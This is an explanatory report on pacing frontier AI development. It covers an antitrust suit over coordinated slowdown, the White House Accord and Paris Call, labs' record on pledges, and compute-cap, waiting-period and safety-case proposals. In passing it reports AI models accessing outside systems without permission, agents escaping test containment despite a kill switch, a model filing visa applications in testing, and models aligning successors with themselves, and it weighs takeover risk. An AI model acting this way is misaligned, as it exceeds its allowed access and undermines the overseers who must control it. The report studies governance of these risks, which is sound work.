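On September 18, 2026, six days after Dario Amodei published his plan for pacing AI, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They accuse the companies of violating antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development. The suit may well fail, but companies that want to slow down together need to make promises and check on each other, and a court could treat both as evidence of a cartel.

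### What the subscribers claim

The four plaintiffs want to represent every paying subscriber to these services in the country, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They say that most of the coordination took place in public on September 12, when the heads of AI at the other three companies endorsed Amodei's essay. They trace its beginnings to the July employee statement, whose signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They claim subscribers will be harmed by getting less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition.

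The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also acknowledge that AI could be dangerous. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements.

News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling in the case. In another suit by ChatGPT users, the plaintiffs alleged that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The judge refused to send the claims to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim was about one company's power over another, so its dismissal is a poor guide to how a court will treat an alleged agreement among four rivals.

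### Whether public statements can form an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company that slows down alone does not violate it. Neither do rivals who watch each other and independently decide to slow down, a practice lawyers call conscious parallelism. An agreement does not have to be written or secret, but since the Supreme Court decided *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs' complaints must include facts beyond parallel behavior that plausibly suggest one.

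The public evidence looks weak by that standard. The other leaders endorsed Amodei's essay without naming a speed, a date or a penalty. The misbehavior of its own models gave OpenAI an independent reason for its September pause. Google kept up its rapid releases, which also makes it harder to show that subscribers lost anything.

Altman's reply may be the most useful to the plaintiffs. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start providing confidence about its safety. His statement falls well short of a promise to slow down. Private messages between the companies could change that assessment, but the plaintiffs will probably see them only if their complaint is not dismissed.

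The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal terms for ending a price war. Conditional offers are therefore riskier than plain announcements. By June 2026, Anthropic's research institute had written that the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In an assurance game, such a statement gives rivals a reason to hold back, but an antitrust lawyer might read it as an offer.

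The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would probably be acting legally, because they make no promises and each slows down only in response to what it sees. But they need fast, reliable information about each other's progress. If real companies arranged to exchange that information, plaintiffs could cite the exchange as evidence of an agreement.

### Automatic illegality and the safety defense

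Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning that defendants cannot justify them once plaintiffs prove they exist. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an output limit, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

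The companies could argue for the more lenient test. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors cooperate, though the NCAA still lost. AI companies can sell their products without each other's help, so they would have to persuade a court that a shared risk of catastrophe also justifies the lenient test.

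Safety might not count as a justification under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It closely resembles the main argument for pacing AI, which is that competition makes developers cut corners.

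Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But that could also hurt the companies' defense, because the rule of reason weighs effects on competition, not harm to bystanders. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the engineers' case may rule out weighing competition against other benefits. The same expert worries that if safety could excuse a restraint, so could many other social goals.

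The companies might do better to argue that a safer model is a better product, so a delay improves what subscribers are buying. This argument would work best for a short delay to fix a specific fault and worst for a general slowdown in AI research.

The design of a pause also affects the legal risk. Felstead considers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposed scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low. If the developers sign a contract with one another to stop, the contract may be illegal per se. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's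 product. Felstead's central point is that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also help prove that an agreement exists.

Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million people, their losses over a year would be $120 million and the award would be $360 million. Any one defendant might have to pay the full amount. These numbers are invented, but even an award several times larger would be small next to the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale. The stronger deterrents are probably years of litigation, the power of state attorneys general to sue regardless of what federal officials think, and the Justice Department's power to prosecute per se violations as crimes.

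### Sharing warnings carries less risk

Companies can exchange safety information with much less legal risk than they can agree on how fast to develop AI. OpenAI could explain to its rivals how its agents escaped a test environment without anyone promising to produce less, and the rivals may be able to release safer products sooner as a result. A court would normally weigh the effects of such an exchange. The risk increases when the companies discuss prices, release dates or plans for the next training run.

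Even so, fear of antitrust law may discourage useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, includes joint safety testing and pooled resources among the projects it might deter. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, he argued that the perception that enforcers might act can by itself deter a cautious company.

But a company cannot tell from information about dangers whether its rivals have slowed down. It also needs information about their speed, which is commercially sensitive. An embedded evaluator who reported only whether a company was keeping to a limit would reduce the legal risk of exchanging information, but if the companies had agreed on the limit among themselves, that agreement could still be challenged.

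### Whether a slowdown protects incumbents

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said three days after Amodei's essay that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. At the end of September, the FTC began investigating AI companies over possible harm to consumers, not over the slowdown (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

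Other critics were blunter. The Trump administration called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the bid a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

The economic argument behind these suspicions is sound. Suppose two companies split a market evenly, and each spends money on research to avoid falling behind. If both halve their research spending, each saves money and keeps its share, while customers pay the same for models that improve more slowly. The two companies would want this deal even if AI were perfectly safe.

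The reply is that companies facing a shared disaster have another reason to slow down. In the main example of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, if there were no danger, each firm would get 0.5 when all race and only 0.4 when all pace themselves. The firms therefore pace themselves only because a disaster would end their profits. But the model leaves out the cost of research, which a cartel would save. AI companies spend heavily on research and computing power, so they could plausibly want both to avoid a disaster and to save money.

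The terms of a slowdown are better evidence of whether it protects incumbents than anyone's stated motives are. A limit that applies only to the most advanced models lets followers catch up, so it is a poor way to protect incumbents. A costly test that every developer must pass burdens small companies most. Ferguson's objection is much stronger against such a test, and Amodei's September plan could have led to either kind of rule.

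### Routes to lawful coordination

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and, if the partners notify the government, limits damages to actual losses. Two companies could use it to develop safety tests together, but it generally does not protect a promise to hold back other research.

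AI companies could also write safety standards through an independent body. One of the Chamber's experts thinks this might be effective under existing law. A standard could specify which tests a model should pass or how to secure its weights, and leave each company to decide how fast to work. But another expert warns that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for instance, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity.

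Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new ones. Companies can also describe a specific plan and ask for a Justice Department business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion. In a favorable letter, the department says that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan. Subscribers and states could still sue, so a letter would reduce the legal risk of a slowdown but not eliminate it.

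Companies have much stronger protection when they lobby together. Under a doctrine that dates from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may jointly ask the government for a law even if their aim is to hurt rivals. The employee statement is therefore weak evidence for the plaintiffs, because its signatories asked the US government to act. But the doctrine would not excuse a private deal between companies to slow down while they wait for the government's answer.

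Congress could remove more of the risk with an exemption. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information about defined security risks, including weapons, loss of control and some forms of AI self-improvement. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI without the Justice Department's approval, as long as they first notified it in writing of the risk and the planned restriction.

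The second part gets little publicity. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage and doesn't mention delaying development. In its endorsement, Google likewise praises the sharing of threat information and work on standards. The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, market division and boycotts from protection only in the information-sharing part, although a price-fixing deal would presumably fail the bill's other tests.

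The purpose test is the most demanding. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served any purpose other than security. The profit-seeking firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* might struggle to prove this, since they reduce the danger only to protect their earnings. Subscribers could still sue and force the companies to defend themselves in court. The attorney general could also seek to block a slowdown that was likely to increase security risks overall, for instance by helping a less careful developer catch up.

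A June proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives would require companies to notify the FTC as well. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Ferguson's and Hawley's reactions suggest that winning support for the idea became harder once the companies openly asked to slow down.

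Felstead considers a legal mandate the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and none of them would have to trust the others' promises. Informal encouragement from officials protects companies much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had propped up gasoline prices during the Depression and argued that the government had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that such approval would not have made them immune, because Congress had not authorized it.

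## The White House Accord and other pledges without penalties

On September 29, 2026, eleven days after the subscribers filed their antitrust suit, Donald Trump and the heads of six American companies signed a safety pledge at the White House. Six weeks later, a different group of governments and companies signed another in Paris. Neither pledge limits how fast anyone may develop AI or sets a penalty for breaking it. Companies have made similar promises since 2023, so there is some evidence of how well they keep them.

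### What the six companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

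The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. In the first, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This is the only clause that promises a result, so outsiders could show that a company had broken it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this clause to incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar ones.

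In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls "are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. But "as intended" presumably means as the company intended. If a company sets an alarm to go off after a model's thousandth attempt to break into another system, an auditor can confirm that it does and report that the control works, even though the alarm should have gone off at the first attempt. The third layer doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe enough to train or use.

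In the fourth layer, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them. This could help when executives ignore safety staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models started hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The committee has less power at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and so can replace the directors.

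The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

### What the Accord leaves out

Amodei had published his plan for pacing AI 17 days before the Accord. The Accord contains a weaker version of his first step, outside evaluators, but none of the limits on speed in his second. A company can therefore keep every promise in it while racing as fast as before. Neither Google's rapid releases in October and November nor OpenAI's new flagship model broke the Accord.

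The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it, and it has no penalties or enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings.

Keeping the audits secret makes them much less useful for slowing a race, because an auditor who reports only to Meta's board gives Google no reason to trust Meta. Even a published audit would help only a little, because the auditor checks safety controls, not the speed of research.

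The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The first incident and the first deadlines

In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A model that applies for visas has arguably accessed a technical system in an unintended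 way, which the first layer was meant to prevent. But the Accord provides no procedure for deciding whether Anthropic broke its promise or what should happen if it did.

The companies and the task force set the first deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027. The promise about the board is softer, because each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by the end of January, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

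These dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but the tasks are easy. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover. Anthropic had already given three outside groups employee-like access by the end of November, so it may have little left to do by the first deadline.

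In September, Andrew Ferguson urged deep suspicion of AI companies that wanted an antitrust exemption. He attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force. His presence may reassure companies that they can discuss safety standards together, but it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

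*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both pledges, so they have made promises in Paris that Google, their closest competitor, has not.

Some of those promises go further than the Accord. Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting the models down, including during training and internal use. A company cannot reliably pause a model it cannot shut down, and TechSpot had reported in September that a kill switch failed when an OpenAI model escaped containment. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let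 competitors and the public compare them.

The wording is weaker where a promise might be more burdensome. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can probably satisfy this without changing what it does. The signatories recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" them warn each other about serious incidents. They also published differing texts. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

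CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc notes that it also sets no shared limits on risk. Every signatory may end up with a working shutdown mechanism, but each will decide for itself when a model is dangerous enough to shut down.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing, protection of model weights and watermarks on AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and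 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure openness as well as behavior. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it, to avoid helping thieves. Rivals and regulators, like the researchers, would then have trouble telling it apart from a company that has done nothing. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they keep their commitments, in a form others can verify.

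Vague terms also made some of the 2023 commitments hard to break. The watermarking promise in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking technology. The companies promised to develop that technology but set no deadline, so nobody could show that they were late.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That is closer to a conditional pause than anything in the Accord or the Paris Call, but each company was to set its own thresholds.

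By 2025 twelve developers had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve were among the 20 signatories, so 60% of signatories had kept the simplest part of the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the researchers estimated that a company could reach 52% by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. Because the criteria were stricter than the Seoul promises, a low score does not prove that a company broke its word, but it does suggest that a company could keep its word with a weak framework.

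The frameworks have since become fuller. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. It still found that they "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing suggests that the companies acted at least partly because binding law was approaching.

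### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies' policies allow them to relax their own commitments. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

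Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. It wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse course on version 3.0. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's precautions could also depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

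The reasoning behind these clauses is that a company's safeguards do little good once a rival has made the same danger available to everyone. This is convincing for some kinds of misuse, because if anyone can download a model that helps to make a weapon, a second company's filters stop very few people. It is much less convincing for loss of control. If each unsafe model has an independent 10% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, a second company that follows the first raises the total risk from 10% to 19%.

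These exit clauses also make a policy less reassuring to rivals. OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on those of the rival that triggers the clause, so one careless developer could allow several careful ones to weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than its own. Rivals can see from the policy that OpenAI's restraint depends partly on the least careful company at the frontier.

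A company can also promise to slow down if its rivals do, as Anthropic has offered. This makes restraint safer for everyone else, whereas a promise to relax when others relax makes one defection more likely to spread. Both promises depend on a company knowing what its rivals are doing, but the Accord's audits are not required to provide that information.

### Whether pledges without penalties help

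Pledges have helped create common standards. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. The Seoul signatories then promised to write their own. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Companies that don't can be fined. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws on the California law, the European Union's code of practice and the companies' own policies, which shows how much they now overlap. It was easier for lawmakers to specify these documents because companies were already writing them.

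But the path from pledge to law took more than two years. In the earlier example of a regulator acting on old readings, effort at the frontier doubles every nine months, so it would grow about eightfold in that time. The delay is also well beyond the example's 13-month limit. This rough comparison suggests that waiting for a pledge to become law is too slow a way to steer a race.

Pledges also give outsiders a standard to hold companies to. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation that usually accompanies a new model, and published the documentation some weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The lawmakers could point to a specific promise, but nobody had the authority to decide whether Google had broken it.

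Even voluntary public promises may carry slight legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can treat false claims to customers as a deceptive practice, and the Accord's signatories presented their audits as a way to give customers confidence. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might therefore face an investigation, though hiring an undemanding auditor would carry much less risk.

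The most serious limitation of pledges is that they bind only the companies willing to sign them. A company that expects to win by moving fast can refuse to sign, as Google and Meta did in Paris, or sign only promises that require little change. Even detecting every violation would not stop a signatory from cheating if nobody responded. The Accord would restrain companies more if they agreed on what would happen when an auditor reported a failure.

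Critics also fear that pledges take pressure off legislators. Sacks's reaction supports them. So does *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, in which Duball reads the Accord as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. But Trump was already resisting calls for new AI safety rules when he signed it, so it may have replaced very little legislation. It could have a larger effect on the content of a future law. The companies have said that it may make sense to turn these four layers into law, and they would probably prefer a law they already obey. If Congress copied the Accord's current wording, auditors would have a legal duty to check that each company's controls work as the company intended, but each company could still choose how strict to make them.

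## Proposals to cap research computing or delay the use of new models

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would go further than the White House Accord by having auditors or reviewers control something closer to the speed of research. The first would cap the share of a company's compute used for capability research. The second would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The third would require a company to halt if outside reviewers reject its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use.

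### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the AI Futures Project's plan for a cap. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't, and a job that does both would count as capability work. The company would publish the shares, and an outside auditor would check them. The cap then limits the capability share, as in this example:

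| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company in the example keeps all its chips running and rents far more of them to customers, so a cap should cost it less than a halt would. However, Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that customers are sometimes the cheaper source of extra compute for safety.

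Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want to use the year to arrange a more durable policy.

A cap on research computing would slow research from the first day because researchers would lose most of their computers at once. The AI Futures Project warned in August that companies could reduce this effect by generating training data before the cap takes effect.

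In a longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen suggest that every two weeks a company disclose descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as non-capability work. Two weeks is short compared with the delay limit in Richardson's equations, but the disclosures would measure compute rather than danger.

Dean and Larsen also describe several ways a company could cheat, such as running the work on someone else's chips or labeling capability research as something else. They concede that their basic scheme would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but argue that tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, 40% more than the cap allows.

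Even a company that obeys the cap could slow down less than intended. Epoch AI points out that some kinds of training add much more capability per unit of compute than others, so a capped company would presumably keep the most productive kinds. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 algorithmic improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and doubts that compute caps alone would slow such work much. But the study covers only improvements that succeeded, and researchers also have to test ideas that fail. A cap limits how many they can try.

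### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company can sell a new model immediately but cannot yet use it to make later models more capable. Dario Amodei wants a law that starts with a wait of 60 to 90 days and allows a government agency to lengthen it substantially. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the delay to two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
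|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimates for the shorter wait assume that developers maintain it throughout the period of rapid progress.

A waiting period before researchers can use new models slows research only a little at first, but more as AI takes over the work. Suppose AI makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that the gain of 0.8 has been doubling every four months. A two-month delay would reduce that gain to 0.57, so research would be about 13% slower. Now suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, and that the gain of 9 has been doubling every month. The same delay would reduce that gain to 2.25, initially cutting research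 to about a third of its speed.

The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly accelerate its own development expect to lose little from a waiting period and so have less reason to oppose one. The project has suggested a wait of nine months.

A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in small steps. Amodei's version applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company might argue that no single step was significant. It could also use a rival's newest public model for its research, or let an outside firm do the research with its own new model and buy the results. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that auditors enforcing a waiting period need to account for all of a company's compute, much as they would for a cap. Otherwise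 the company could run the forbidden model on chips the auditors don't know about.

The 60-day delay limits the speed of progress, but it does not depend on whether a model is dangerous. If a model is misaligned and nobody notices within 60 days, the company can use it to develop its successor on day 61. Still, the delay gives customers and outside testers a chance to find the problem first. It also postpones the arrival of models capable enough to sabotage AI research or pass their own goals on to the next model.

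In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean rate compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has its greatest effect later. They think the choice is close enough that people should push for whichever is more politically feasible.

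### Fixed limits and limits that depend on risk

Lifland distinguishes *unconditional pacing*, a limit set in advance that applies whatever happens, from *conditional pacing*, a restriction that applies only when some condition holds.

The 15% cap is unconditional, so auditors need to measure only the share of compute used for research, not how dangerous the models are. But the cap doesn't tighten if it is too loose for the real danger, and it keeps slowing research unnecessarily if the danger is smaller than people feared.

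*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes the usual version of safety-case pacing, in which a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company must immediately halt development until it has addressed their concerns; otherwise, it can continue at the same pace. This pacing is a form of feedback because the auditors' judgment of risk determines whether the company slows down.

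Some proposals fall in between. In the AI Futures Project's August version of the compute plan, the government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust the compute shares accordingly. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes an "if-then" rule. Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to safety research, resilience or serving customers. IFP thinks such thresholds could help people with different forecasts compromise, since those who expect no rapid acceleration also expect the restrictions never to apply.

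The AI Futures Project has also outlined a numerical version of risk-based pacing, in which several outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. In its example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project estimates that risk limits might reduce that chance to around 40% without letting China get ahead. For three companies, it puts the corresponding limit at roughly 1% per company per month, which it accepts is enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

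A small mistake in such a reading could have very serious consequences. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month, their combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the assessors are too optimistic and each company's true monthly risk is 2%, the combined risk over the same period is 64%, even though every company's assessed risk stayed within the limit. An assessor who is too pessimistic could stop a safe company while a less careful one catches up.

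Companies would also have strong reasons to influence the assessors. The AI Futures Project expects companies to argue that their models aren't risky, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. It also worries that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap leaves less room for favoritism because every company gets the same limit.

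### Whether safety cases brake too late

Westover compares safety-case pacing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. Theft is another reason to slow down early, because a company about to build a dangerous model already has most of the recipe, and anyone who steals it won't have to submit a safety case. Westover adds that rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later. Accepting a burdensome restriction now gives them evidence, which players in an assurance game lack.

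Defenders of risk-based pacing reply that developers can also slow down too early. The AI Futures Project made this argument in August, when it called a well-run risk limit its best guess at the ideal system. A constant cap on compute gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter models can help with safety research. It also thinks the United States can slow down alone by only about a year before China catches up, so slowing down early may leave less time to slow down later.

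The project also argues that risk limits reward companies for reducing risk in ways other than going slowly. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor with itself, the company should stop using the model and fix the problem. Unlike a compute cap, a risk limit gives the company a particular reason to do so. It also favors safer designs that cost more to run.

According to elifland and romeo, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in November that blocking the internal use of models was preferable to reallocating compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment. Blocking internal use partly answers the objection that restrictions take effect too late. A company that must pass review before its own researchers can use a model has to stop earlier than one that needs approval only for public release, and before the model can help build a successor.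 The AI Futures Project also credits Hubinger with inspiring its proposal that companies spend a minimum share of compute on published safety research, so he isn't against compute rules in general.

Reviewers could step in even earlier. Amodei wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model, as well as before they use it internally. But before training, reviewers have no model to test and must rely on forecasts, which makes it harder to tell where the danger begins.

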